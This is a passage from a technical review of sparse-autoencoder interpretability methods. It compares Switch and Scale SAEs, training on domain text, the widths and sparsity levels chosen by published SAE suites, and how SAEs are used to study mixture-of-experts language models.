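The most probable expert, j, applies its own encoder, TopK rule and decoder, and the SAE scales the result by the expert's probability:

$$\hat{x} = p_j(x)\,E_j(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The scaling gives the router a gradient to learn from. An extra loss encourages the router to send about the same number of tokens to each expert.

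Training a Switch SAE with N experts uses about 2nd/N weights per token instead of 2nd, where n is the total number of latents and d is the input dimension. With eight experts of 24,576 latents each, it has 196,608 latents but needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary SAE with 24,576, although it still has to store all the weights.

In a Switch SAE, the experts are parts of the SAE, and the subject model can be of any kind. Mudide and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, neither of which is a mixture-of-experts model. An SAE trained on a mixture-of-experts model can be an ordinary SAE with a single encoder.

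On GPT-2 small, with k = 32, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. At equal width, however, they were less accurate. With eight experts and k = 64, Mudide and colleagues measured the following shares of variance explained:

| Activations | TopK | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 |
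| GPT-2 layer 8, feed-forward output | 0.782 | 0.733 |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 |

One cause is duplicated latents. Latents in different experts can never be active on the same token, so each expert needs its own copy of any feature that occurs with many others. If one expert handles music and another handles cooking, both need a latent for French text. Between 5% and 10% of latents in Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with practically none in TopK SAEs of the same total width. A researcher who wants to find all French text with a Switch SAE has to find every copy of the latent, a problem similar to feature splitting.

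Language models could explain the latents of Switch SAEs about as well as those of TopK SAEs that used the same compute per token. At equal total width, explanations of Switch latents correctly predicted more of the cases in which a latent fired but also produced more false positives. Mudide and colleagues attribute this to duplicates of common features. They didn't test steering or other uses, which the duplicates might make harder.

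*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the duplication by using at least two experts per token. Its Scale SAE keeps the k largest scores across all the selected experts, so one expert can supply most of the active latents when its scores are higher. With 64 experts and two active, there are 2,016 possible pairs, so an expert for French text could be paired with one for music or one for cooking.

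The Scale SAE also stretches the encoder weights away from their average. If W̄ is the average encoder direction of an expert, the SAE replaces each direction W with

$$\hat{W} = \bar{W} + (1+\omega)(W - \bar{W})$$

where training sets ω. In the experiments, ω always became positive, which makes the directions within an expert more different from one another. An ordinary encoder could learn the same directions without this formula, so the benefit must come from making them easier to learn.

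Xu and colleagues report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier SAEs with experts. In their tests on GPT-2, moving from one active expert to two gave most of the improvement, and adding more made little difference. The stretching more than halved the share of near-duplicates at an L0 of 16.

The comparison with Switch SAEs is reasonably fair, because both designs had 24,576 latents in total and scored 768 of them per token. The comparison with ordinary SAEs is much less informative, because Xu and colleagues gave the TopK and Gated SAEs only 768 latents, an expansion factor of 1, to match the computation per token. The Scale SAE's error was 37% to 43% lower than that of the best alternative at L0s of 32 to 128, but this doesn't show how it compares with an ordinary SAE of 24,576 latents. That comparison is needed to tell whether using several experts recovers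 the accuracy that Switch SAEs lose at equal width.

### Changing the training text

Under Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule, researchers can capture a rare concept by training on text where the concept is more common, instead of widening the dictionary. If a medical term occurs once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of medical text, an SAE trained on the medical text might need only about 100,000 live latents for the term to get its own latent.

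*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies this idea to medicine. Its SAEs, trained on medical text, had latents that were more interpretable and much more specific than the medical latents in Gemma Scope. The paper also concludes from their low reconstruction error that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a field requires. That conclusion is too strong, because text from one field is less varied and so easier to reconstruct, which makes low error even weaker evidence that the latents match the features.

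Muhamed and colleagues designed a version for rare concepts, the Specialized SAE, in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024). As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, they use search methods to collect relevant text from a large dataset, casting the net widely so as not to miss rare cases. They also replace the average loss over a batch with a tilted loss, whose usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

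where 𝓛ᵢ is the ordinary SAE loss on example i and B is the batch size. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, while a larger t puts more weight on examples with a high loss. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and one example, which contains a rare concept, has a loss of 5. The rare example has 10% of the influence on training under the ordinary average but 86% at t = 1. The tilted loss gives the same extra weight to examples that are hard to reconstruct for other reasons, such as garbled text.

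Another option is to keep a general SAE and train a small second one on its reconstruction error on text from the target field. The new latents then don't have to relearn common features such as punctuation. Fine-tuning the general SAE on the same text is simpler, but it may lower the error by slightly adjusting the latents for common features without learning any rare features.

All these approaches require the researcher to know the field in advance, which removes part of the advantage SAEs have when the concept is unknown. The latents may also be unreliable outside the field. For example, a latent for a drug name might fire on unrelated words in a legal contract if the SAE was never trained to distinguish them.

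### Better features or only a lower error

Matryoshka training has the strongest evidence of improving the features an SAE finds. It reduced absorption by about 90% at the same width and L0 while explaining slightly less variance, so better reconstruction can't account for the result. Matryoshka SAEs also detected the known features of *SynthSAEBench* better than any other design. But on a chess model, where researchers can compare latents with known properties of the board, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found no significant advantage over other designs, and a slight disadvantage at L0s above 150. Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none of the heavily overlapping synthetic features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that SAEs trained with different seeds or L0s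 will find the same features.

The demonstrated benefit of BatchTopK is better reconstruction at a given average k, but its absorption rate of 0.49 shows that it doesn't prevent the errors that come with width. It can be combined with Matryoshka training, and the Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma used it to select their active latents. AdaptiveK may do more than lower the error, but the SAEs tested had too little training to settle the question.

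Switch SAEs reduce the compute needed for a given width, but they don't make each latent better. They could help researchers reach rare concepts that an ordinary SAE using the same compute would miss, but the published tests measure error, duplication and explanation scores, not how many new concepts the extra latents cover. Using several experts improves the dictionary by reducing duplicates. Training on a specific field has the most direct effect on which features the SAE finds, and is the better choice when a researcher knows the field and has enough text from it.

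## How published projects choose width and k

Even with better training methods, researchers still have to choose a width and a level of sparsity. Teams that release open suites of sparse autoencoders usually train several settings and let users choose, while researchers with a single question usually pick one setting, because each extra autoencoder costs money to train and more to interpret.

### Settings in use

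*Qwen-Scope* sets the width for every dense model to 16 times the model's hidden size, with a k of 50 or 100. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same widths across model sizes, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 latents at every layer of five Gemma 3 models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of why language models use external tools unnecessarily, scales both width and k with the hidden size d, setting width to 8d and k to d/32, rounded down.

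Two other projects compared several settings before choosing one. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the speech models Whisper and HuBERT. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. For the open suites, the table lists the widths available at every layer.

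| Project | Subject model | Hidden size | Width | Expansion factor | k or L0 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (Llama Scope) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768; 131,072 | 8; 32 | 50 | Several sizes help in studying splitting and very rare features |
| Lieberum and colleagues (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384; 65,536 | 7.1; 28.4 | Several | Range of sparsity levels, to compare error |
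| Lieberum and colleagues (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16,384; 131,072 | 4.6; 36.6 | Several | As above |
| McDougall and colleagues (Gemma Scope 2) | Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 16,384; 262,144 | 26; 410 | 10; 100 | Range of L0s, to compare error |
| McDougall and colleagues (Gemma Scope 2) | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 16,384; 262,144 | 3; 49 | 10; 100 | As above |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 16 | 50; 100 | Width scales with hidden size |
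| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 | 50; 100 | As above |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 16 | 50; 100 | As above |
| *To Call or Not to Call* | Qwen3.5-9B and five others | 4,096 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 32,768 | 8 | 128 | Formula only |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper-small, HuBERT-base | 768 | 6,144 | 8 | 50 | Factors of 8 and 32 had similar error |
| Bouzid and colleagues | MAIRA-2 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4 | 256 | Balance of error, sparsity and explanation cost |

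Even at the same hidden size, the choices differ widely. Four projects studied models with a hidden size of 4,096, and their dictionaries range from 16,384 to 131,072 latents. The average latent fires once every 64 tokens in the MAIRA-2 dictionary and once every 2,621 in the wider Llama Scope dictionary. For versions of the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, one project used 32,768 latents with a k of 128, and another used 65,536 latents with a k of 50 or 100.

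Researchers have reasons to keep either the expansion factor or the width constant across models. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, which favours letting the width grow with the model. But Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule doesn't depend on the hidden size, so a researcher who wants the same concepts in a small and a large model might start with equal widths. There is little evidence that keeping either one constant gives the best width for a particular model.

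Lieberum and colleagues find it intuitive to use the widest practical dictionary, since wider ones reconstruct better at the same sparsity. But they warn that the extra latents may represent frequent combinations of existing features, and say it is unclear whether that makes a dictionary more or less useful. To help others investigate, they also released dictionaries in six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, for one middle layer of each of the two smaller models.

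The k in a dictionary's name may also differ from its L0 in use. He et al. trained with k = 50, then replaced the top-k selection with a threshold that lets through 50 latents per token on average. On documents of about 8,000 tokens, much longer than those used in training, L0 rose to 55 and the error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data.

During training, they also tracked how often latents fired. They accepted about 10% of latents never firing in 100,000 tokens, and aimed for fewer than 2% to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. The inactive share includes latents that fire very rarely as well as training failures, so they allowed a higher share in wider dictionaries.

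### What a wider dictionary costs

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 and 131,072 latents at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, which allows a practical comparison of the two widths. The figures below cover only the residual stream and one sparsity level. They assume six arithmetic operations per weight per training token, 16 bytes of memory per weight during training (for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's two stored numbers), and 4 bytes per weight afterwards. The last row assumes that explaining and testing one latent with a language model costs one cent.

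| | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per SAE | 117 million | 940 million |
| Training tokens | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens per latent | 244,000 | 61,000 |
| Operations to train one SAE | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Memory to train one SAE | 1.9 GB | 15 GB |
| Storage for 42 layers | 20 GB | 158 GB |
| Latents in 42 layers | 688,000 | 5.5 million |
| Cost of explaining them all | $6,900 | $55,000 |

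The wider SAE has eight times as many weights and was trained on twice as many tokens, so training it took 16 times as much compute. It still had only a quarter as many tokens per latent. Matching the narrower SAE's ratio would have required 32 billion tokens and 64 times the compute.

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of the larger width on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. Many research groups could train one such SAE, but training one for each of 42 layers would take the same eight chips about six weeks, and each additional sparsity level would take another six. The whole Gemma Scope project used more than a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3.

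Wide SAEs take a lot of memory to train, and a lot of storage if researchers want one for every layer. A million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B has about 7.5 billion weights and needs roughly 120 GB during training, so researchers have to divide it among several chips. Million-latent SAEs at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would have about 700 billion weights, roughly 26 times as many as the model itself. McDougall and colleagues trained million-latent SAEs at only four layers of each model, and Lieberum and colleagues at only three layers of each of the two smaller Gemma 2 models.

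The training activations take up far more space than the SAEs. In 32-bit precision, 8 billion activation vectors from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues saved the vectors because they estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days costs at most about a tenth as much as regenerating them with the subject model. SAEs of any width or sparsity can train on the same saved vectors, so a second setting costs less than the first. However, training one SAE at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, which can be difficult to achieve.

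Increasing k adds little to training compute or storage, but it gives researchers more active latents to read. Tracing a computation through all 42 layers with one SAE per layer involves 2,100 active latents per token at k = 50 and 4,200 at k = 100. Explaining a whole dictionary takes about the same amount of work at either k because the number of latents doesn't change.

### Two projects that compared settings

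Aparin and colleagues compared expansion factors of 8 and 32, with k from 25 to 200, on layer 12 of their speech models. Reconstruction error was similar at both factors, so they chose 8 and k = 50 for all later experiments. Choosing the smaller width was reasonable because it needs less compute, but the similarity is unexpected, since other projects usually found lower error with four times as many latents. They used no auxiliary loss, so dead latents may have cancelled much of the benefit of the larger width.

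The two widths may have different latents despite their similar error. When Aparin and colleagues studied how speech information is distributed over the dictionary, they had to suppress about 1,150 of the 6,144 latents (19%) to remove the ability to recognise the spoken letter "A". They attribute this to redundancy and to the way speech models spread information over many parts. Repeating the test with 24,576 latents would help to separate these explanations from the effect of width. The number of latents to suppress should stay roughly constant if the speech information itself requires about 1,150 directions, and rise if wider dictionaries split each property further.

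They also found that more than half of the latents reappeared in training with a different random seed, counting two latents as the same if they fired on mostly the same inputs. For HuBERT, the share was 51% in the last layer but 7% in the first. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds fell as width and k increased, so these percentages depend on the chosen width and k as well as on the speech model.

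Bouzid and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK, trying expansion factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and k values of 32, 64, 128 and 256. A factor of 16 reconstructed best, but they chose 4 as a compromise between reconstruction, sparsity and the work of explaining the latents. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o 50 examples to write a description from and used another 200 to test it. The 16,384 latents at a factor of 4 needed about 4.1 million examples, while a factor of 16 would have needed 16.4 million.

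Bouzid and colleagues chose a k of 256 because it gave the best reconstruction and the fewest dead latents, and they noted that earlier work on a multimodal model had used similar settings. Both this k and their expansion factor of 16 were the largest values they tried. Reconstruction error usually falls as either number grows, so a comparison based on error tends to favour the largest value available. The cost of explanations gave them a reason to limit the width but not k.

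Their main goal was to find latents that people can interpret, and the results were modest. They scored explanations by F1. Only 288 latents (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, which they treat as the level of random guessing. Explanations usually had higher recall than precision, so they tended to be too broad. A smaller k might have produced more specific latents, since Karvonen and colleagues found that lower L0s often improved explanation scores.

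Several other causes are plausible. GPT-4o saw only text, although MAIRA-2 also processes images, and the SAE trained on only 34.7 million vectors, less than a hundredth as many as the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries. Bouzid and colleagues suggest better explanation methods, including ones that can use the images. Explaining a random sample of a few hundred latents at each k would have shown whether k mattered, with a small fraction of the work needed to explain a whole dictionary.

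### What the choices can prove

A published setting shows that training can work at that width and k, but not that another width or k would have worked less well. For example, *Qwen-Scope* reports that almost all of its SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents, including those for a 27-billion-parameter model.

Repeated use of a setting is also weak evidence for it, because projects borrow from one another. McDougall and colleagues kept most of the training method from the first Gemma Scope, and Bouzid and colleagues compared their settings with earlier work. Borrowing may also explain why k = 50 is popular. Its popularity would be stronger evidence if several groups had compared other values on their own tasks and independently settled on 50. In two models, the indicators tested by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggested an L0 of about 200, well above the most common choice.

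Some findings may depend on the SAE's settings. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues identified latents that fire more strongly when a model decides to use a tool, and others that fire more strongly when it asks the user for missing information. Five or fewer latents were usually enough to predict the decision almost as well as the full activation vector. A wider dictionary might split the same property among more latents, so that number may depend on the dictionary as well as the model.

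They also compared the average activation of the two groups of latents and found that all six models still leaned towards using a tool when the averages were equal. They interpret this as a built-in bias. But a group's average activation depends partly on how the SAE divides a property among latents, so another width or k could change where the averages are equal. The same direction of bias in all six models makes the result more convincing, but all six SAEs used the same formula for width and k.

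Their steering experiment depends less on this comparison. In five of the six models, adjusting the model along the selected directions to counter the estimated bias raised accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points on requests that didn't need a tool. This suggests the directions are useful even if the exact size of the bias depends on the dictionary.

Open suites make it easier to check such findings at more than one setting. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries and higher L0s reduced the error without significantly affecting explanation scores, although such scores may not reflect mistakes about very specific latents. They also released SAEs trained with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers, so researchers can measure how much a finding changes by chance at a fixed setting. A change between widths is evidence that width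 matters only if it is clearly larger than the change between seeds.

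## Why wider dictionaries are proposed for mixture-of-experts models

*Qwen-Scope* provides dictionaries 16 times the hidden size for all seven of its models. For two of them, the mixture-of-experts (MoE) models Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it also includes dictionaries 64 times the hidden size "to capture more fine-grained representation structure". An MoE model stores many more parameters than a dense model whose activation vectors have the same length, so it might also represent more features in those vectors. That inference is plausible, but researchers have tested only parts of it, and some of their results are evidence against it.

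### The output of an MoE layer

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. An MoE layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. Only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters therefore work on any one token. (These experts belong to the subject model, unlike those of a Switch SAE.)

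Each selected expert j produces a vector $u_j$ of length d, the hidden size. The router gives it a positive weight $g_j$, and the weights of the selected experts add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum

$$y = \sum_{j \in A} g_j\,u_j$$

where A is the set of selected experts. The router can choose eight experts out of 128 in about 1.4 trillion ways, but y always has d entries, and every expert can write to all of them. The model then adds y to the residual stream. Whether an SAE reads y or the residual stream, it receives only a sum, in which features from different experts share the same d dimensions.

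### A comparison that mixes width and k

Both MoE models in *Qwen-Scope* have a hidden size of 2,048. Their narrower dictionaries have 32,768 latents and a k of 50, and their wider ones have 131,072 latents and a k of 100. Any difference between the two could therefore come from width, from k or from both. The law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives a rough idea of the problem, with these normalised errors:

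| Width | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 131,072 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Going from the narrower setting to the wider one lowers the error from 0.45 to 0.35, and about 40% of that drop comes from doubling k from 50 to 100. The numbers would be different for a Qwen model, but the comparison would still mix the effects of width and k. Because k also doubles, the average latent fires half as often in the wider dictionaries as in the narrower ones, rather than a quarter as often.

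*Qwen-Scope*'s account of its training gives no reconstruction errors and doesn't otherwise compare the two dictionary sizes. Its stated reason for the extra width also applies to dense models, since wider dictionaries produce more specific latents for them too. Treating MoE models differently requires a reason to expect more fine structure in them than in dense models with the same hidden size.

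### The argument for more latents

A fixed expansion factor gives larger dense models wider dictionaries, because their hidden size usually grows with the number of parameters, but it doesn't widen the dictionary when a model grows by adding experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, has about 18 times as many parameters as the dense Qwen3-1.7B but the same hidden size, so an expansion factor of 16 gives both models 32,768 latents.

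*Qwen-Scope* doesn't set out a full argument, but one that would justify its choice has four steps:

1. An MoE model has many more parameters than a dense model with the same hidden size. This follows from the architecture.
2. It uses the extra parameters to represent more features. This is an inference. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, but larger models usually also have longer activation vectors, so the finding doesn't isolate the number of parameters.
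3. The extra features are present in the vector that the SAE reconstructs. This is also an inference, since an expert could use its parameters to compute the same features more accurately.
4. A wider SAE uses its new latents for these features instead of splitting ones it already has. Experiments on dense models found that wider dictionaries do both.

Parameter count doesn't explain the widths that *Qwen-Scope* uses for dense models. Its dictionaries have about 19,000 latents per billion parameters for Qwen3-1.7B, but only about 3,000 for Qwen3.5-27B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figure is about 1,100 at an expansion factor of 16 and 4,400 at a factor of 64. The wider MoE dictionary is in line with the one for Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model of similar total size, while the narrower one is small for a model of that size. The comparison makes the factor of 64 look reasonable as a convention, but it isn't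 evidence that the model has enough features to fill the wider dictionary.

The frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues suggests a weaker form of the argument. If the rule also holds at smaller widths and in other models, a dictionary with 131,072 live latents has features for concepts as rare as about one in 131,000 tokens, whatever the subject model. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters probably represents most concepts that common. An MoE model's extra knowledge would then matter mainly at much greater widths, where the dictionary has room for rare features that only the larger model has.

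### A million latents on one layer's output

*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider dictionary to study what the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B do. The team, at ByteDance and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, trained TopK SAEs with 1,048,576 latents, an expansion factor of 512, on layers 4, 30 and 46. Each SAE reconstructs the MoE layer's output, y, instead of the residual stream. Training started with k = 1,000 and lowered it to 100 over the first 10,000 steps, about 3% of the total. Lowering k worked better than raising it in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic experiments.

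Because y is a sum, the activation of a latent splits exactly into contributions from the experts. Let $w_i$ be the encoder direction of latent i and $b_i$ its bias. If the latent is active, its activation is

$$f_i = w_i \cdot y + b_i = \sum_{j \in A} g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

The second form is exact because it only replaces y with the sum over experts. It requires the SAE's input to be y. If the SAE were trained on the residual stream instead, there would be another term for everything the current experts didn't produce, including the outputs of attention and of every earlier layer.

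Suppose four experts contribute 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 to a latent with a bias of −0.2, so its activation is 3.8. Zhuo and colleagues ignore the bias and the negative contributions, and give the other three experts shares of 67%, 22% and 11%. They leave out negative contributions because a strong one makes the latent inactive, leaving no activation to divide. They average the shares over 1.5 billion tokens and rescale them so that each latent's shares add up to 1 across all 128 experts. An expert "dominates" a latent if its final share is at least 0.2. That is about 26 times an equal share, but up to five experts could dominate the same latent.

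| Layer | FVU | One dominating expert | Two | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6% | 57.4% | 32.5% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 25.1% | 62.1% | 23.0% | 13.6% |
| 46 | 7.6% | 56.7% | 36.0% | 3.7% |

More than half of the latents in each layer have exactly one dominating expert. Uneven router weights alone don't explain this. For an active latent on a single token in layer 30, the top contributing expert supplied on average 51% of the total positive contribution, while the largest router weight averaged only 23%. But some extra concentration would appear for any direction, because expert outputs align with it to different degrees. A comparison with random directions would show how much of the concentration is specific to the latents.

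Many of the latents are very specific. Most of those dominated by one expert in layer 30 are about Java programming, including one for "JDBC generated keys" (part of Java's database interface) and another for "ButterKnife Android imports" (a software library). A language model judged that 86.7% of the explanations for this expert's latents concerned Java, compared with 1.9% for a sample from the other experts. Two other experts specialise in web pages (79%) and geometry (78%).

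These results partly support the third step of the argument. Different experts write different things into the shared output, and an SAE can pick them out. But Zhuo and colleagues trained dictionaries of only one width and studied no dense model. Dictionaries with a million latents have very specific latents on dense models too, and Java is common enough in training text that a dictionary with 32,768 latents might have several for it on a dense model as well.

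The number of latents per expert depends on the dictionary's width, so it isn't a count of features either. In layer 30, the average expert dominates about 9,200 latents. Dividing 1,048,576 latents equally among 128 experts gives 8,192, and the average is slightly higher because some latents have two dominating experts. With 32,768 latents and the same pattern of dominance, the average would be under 300. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs may also split or absorb features.

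Each SAE was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens, or about 3,000 per latent. The 131,072-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries had 20 times as many tokens per latent. Many of the rarer latents in these SAEs may therefore be poorly trained. Every latent fired at least once in the 1.5 billion test tokens, but a latent with the average frequency would fire about 143,000 times, so this check is easy to pass.

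### Fine distinctions in the router

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used SAE latents to study how MoE models assign tokens to experts. They argue for what they call superposed specialisation, in which each expert handles a collection of narrow and mostly unrelated properties. This differs from the view that each expert handles a broad domain such as medicine.

They give two reasons to expect this. First, two properties that rarely occur together interfere little if one expert handles both, just as rare features can share dimensions in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Second, MoE training usually penalises a router for using some experts much more than others, so if a batch covers only a few topics, the router has to spread the tokens on each topic over many experts.

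To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 latents that contributed most to each expert's selection, based on an estimate of how much removing a latent would lower the expert's router score relative to the score needed for selection. They then had a language model explain the latents and sorted the explanations into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 latents fell into an average of 10.8 groups in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 expected from random assignment.

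Lasy and colleagues compare these results with the prediction that an expert with a single domain would cover one group. That is a very strict standard, because a domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 groups. But some of the combinations are hard to describe as any domain. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, names of electronic components, and the endings of brand names.

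The experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B look more coherent, though one of them combines coding algorithms with muscle and joint fitness. The difference may come from the models, since gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer, OLMoE has 64 and the Qwen model has 128. It may also come from the measurements, since Zhuo and colleagues measured what an expert writes to the layer's output, while Lasy and colleagues measured what leads the router to select it.

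In both studies, the models make distinctions much finer than broad domains, which fits the reason *Qwen-Scope* gives for its wider dictionaries. But a dense feed-forward network may make the same distinctions without a router, so routing by narrow properties doesn't show that an MoE model's activations contain more features than a dense model's.

Lasy and colleagues also provide some evidence about k. They trained classifiers to predict the router's choices from the latents of SAEs with k = 128, varying how many of the strongest latents they kept on each token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score was 0.28 with one latent, 0.75 with 32 and 0.79 with all 128. A dictionary with a small k may therefore leave out information that the router uses. SAEs trained with k = 128 also gave better predictions than those trained with k = 64 in four of five layers, with by far the largest gain in the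 layer with the highest reconstruction error. None of these comparisons varied the width.

### Settings and errors of MoE dictionaries

The published dictionaries for MoE models have expansion factors from 16 to 512. Lasy and colleagues trained their own for OLMoE-1B-7B and used public ones for gpt-oss-20b:

| Source | Subject model | Activations | Width | Expansion factor | k | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
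| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Residual stream, all layers | 32,768 | 16 | 50 | – |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Residual stream, all layers | 131,072 | 64 | 100 | – |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE output, 3 layers | 1,048,576 | 512 | 100 | 0.076 to 0.251 |
| Lasy and colleagues | OLMoE-1B-7B | Residual stream, 4 layers | 32,768 | 16 | 32 | 0.007 to 0.218 |
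| Lasy and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Residual stream, 5 layers | 131,072 | About 45 | 64 | 0.050 to 0.232 |
| Lasy and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Residual stream, 5 layers | 131,072 | About 45 | 128 | 0.037 to 0.191 |

The OLMoE dictionaries have the ordinary expansion factor of 16 and the smallest k, yet their errors are low in most layers. The FVU was 0.007 in layer 3, 0.024 in layer 7, 0.064 in layer 11 and 0.218 in layer 15, the last layer. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead in every layer except layer 3, where 4% were. An MoE model therefore doesn't always need a wide dictionary for accurate reconstruction.

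Low error may be weak evidence about the features, though, especially if a few tokens with very long activation vectors account for much of the variance. The two models also differ in size, training text and number of experts, so the lower errors on OLMoE don't mean that the narrower dictionaries were better designed.

Errors on a layer's output and on the residual stream aren't comparable either, because the SAEs reconstruct different vectors. The residual stream carries forward the outputs of earlier layers, so a feature from layer 5 may also take up latents in an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 30. An SAE trained on the output of layer 30 only has to represent what that layer adds. The width that a residual-stream SAE needs therefore can't be inferred from the million latents that Zhuo and colleagues used.

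### Evidence for fewer features in an MoE model

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) found fewer features in an MoE model than in a dense model that used the same number of parameters per token. The MoE model had more parameters in total, so extra parameters did not lead to extra features in this small experiment. Both models had five layers and were trained on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories.

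To compare the two models, they trained a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs the activations of both at once. Each latent has one activation but two decoder directions, one for each model. If a latent helps to reconstruct only one model's activations, its decoder direction for the other model should shrink towards zero. For each latent, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac12\left(\frac{\lVert w^{\mathrm{dense}}\rVert - \lVert w^{\mathrm{MoE}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert w^{\mathrm{dense}}\rVert,\ \lVert w^{\mathrm{MoE}}\rVert\big)} + 1\right)$$

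Each latent's score is 0 if only the MoE model uses it, 1 if only the dense model uses it, and 0.5 if its directions in the two models are equally long. Cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7 gave 910 MoE-only latents, 3,226 dense-only latents and 18,940 shared ones. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the third layer's output.

The three categories are only approximate. At a Δ of 0.3, the dense direction is still 60% as long as the MoE direction, so an "MoE-only" latent may contribute to both reconstructions. Δ also doesn't measure whether the two directions point the same way. The crosscoder forced some shared latents to have the same direction in both models, but among the others, many pairs of directions weren't similar, and some were almost exactly opposite. There was no clear gap between the three groups, so other cutoffs would have given different counts.

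Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati had to adjust the method considerably, because crosscoders usually compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. They conclude that the MoE model has fewer but more specialised features. But the MoE-only latents fired more often than the shared ones, which is unexpected for specialised features, and nobody has checked what they respond to. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence against assuming that more total parameters mean more features in a layer's output. The result could still differ in a model with 30 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens, which has far more rare facts to store.

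### Less superposition inside the experts

Other studies find that individual experts represent features more cleanly than dense networks do. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, in 12 language models. Each classifier used between one and 64 neurons from a single expert or dense feed-forward network. Single-neuron classifiers did much better on MoE models than on dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The gap narrowed as classifiers used more neurons, which suggests that dense networks spread each concept over more of them.

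Total parameters don't seem to explain the advantage, because OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B. Models that use a smaller share of their experts did better still. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

However, the comparison favours MoE models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best result for each concept from all experts in all layers, and an MoE model has many more candidates than a dense model with one network per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which excluded many inputs on which a neuron might have fired for an unrelated reason.

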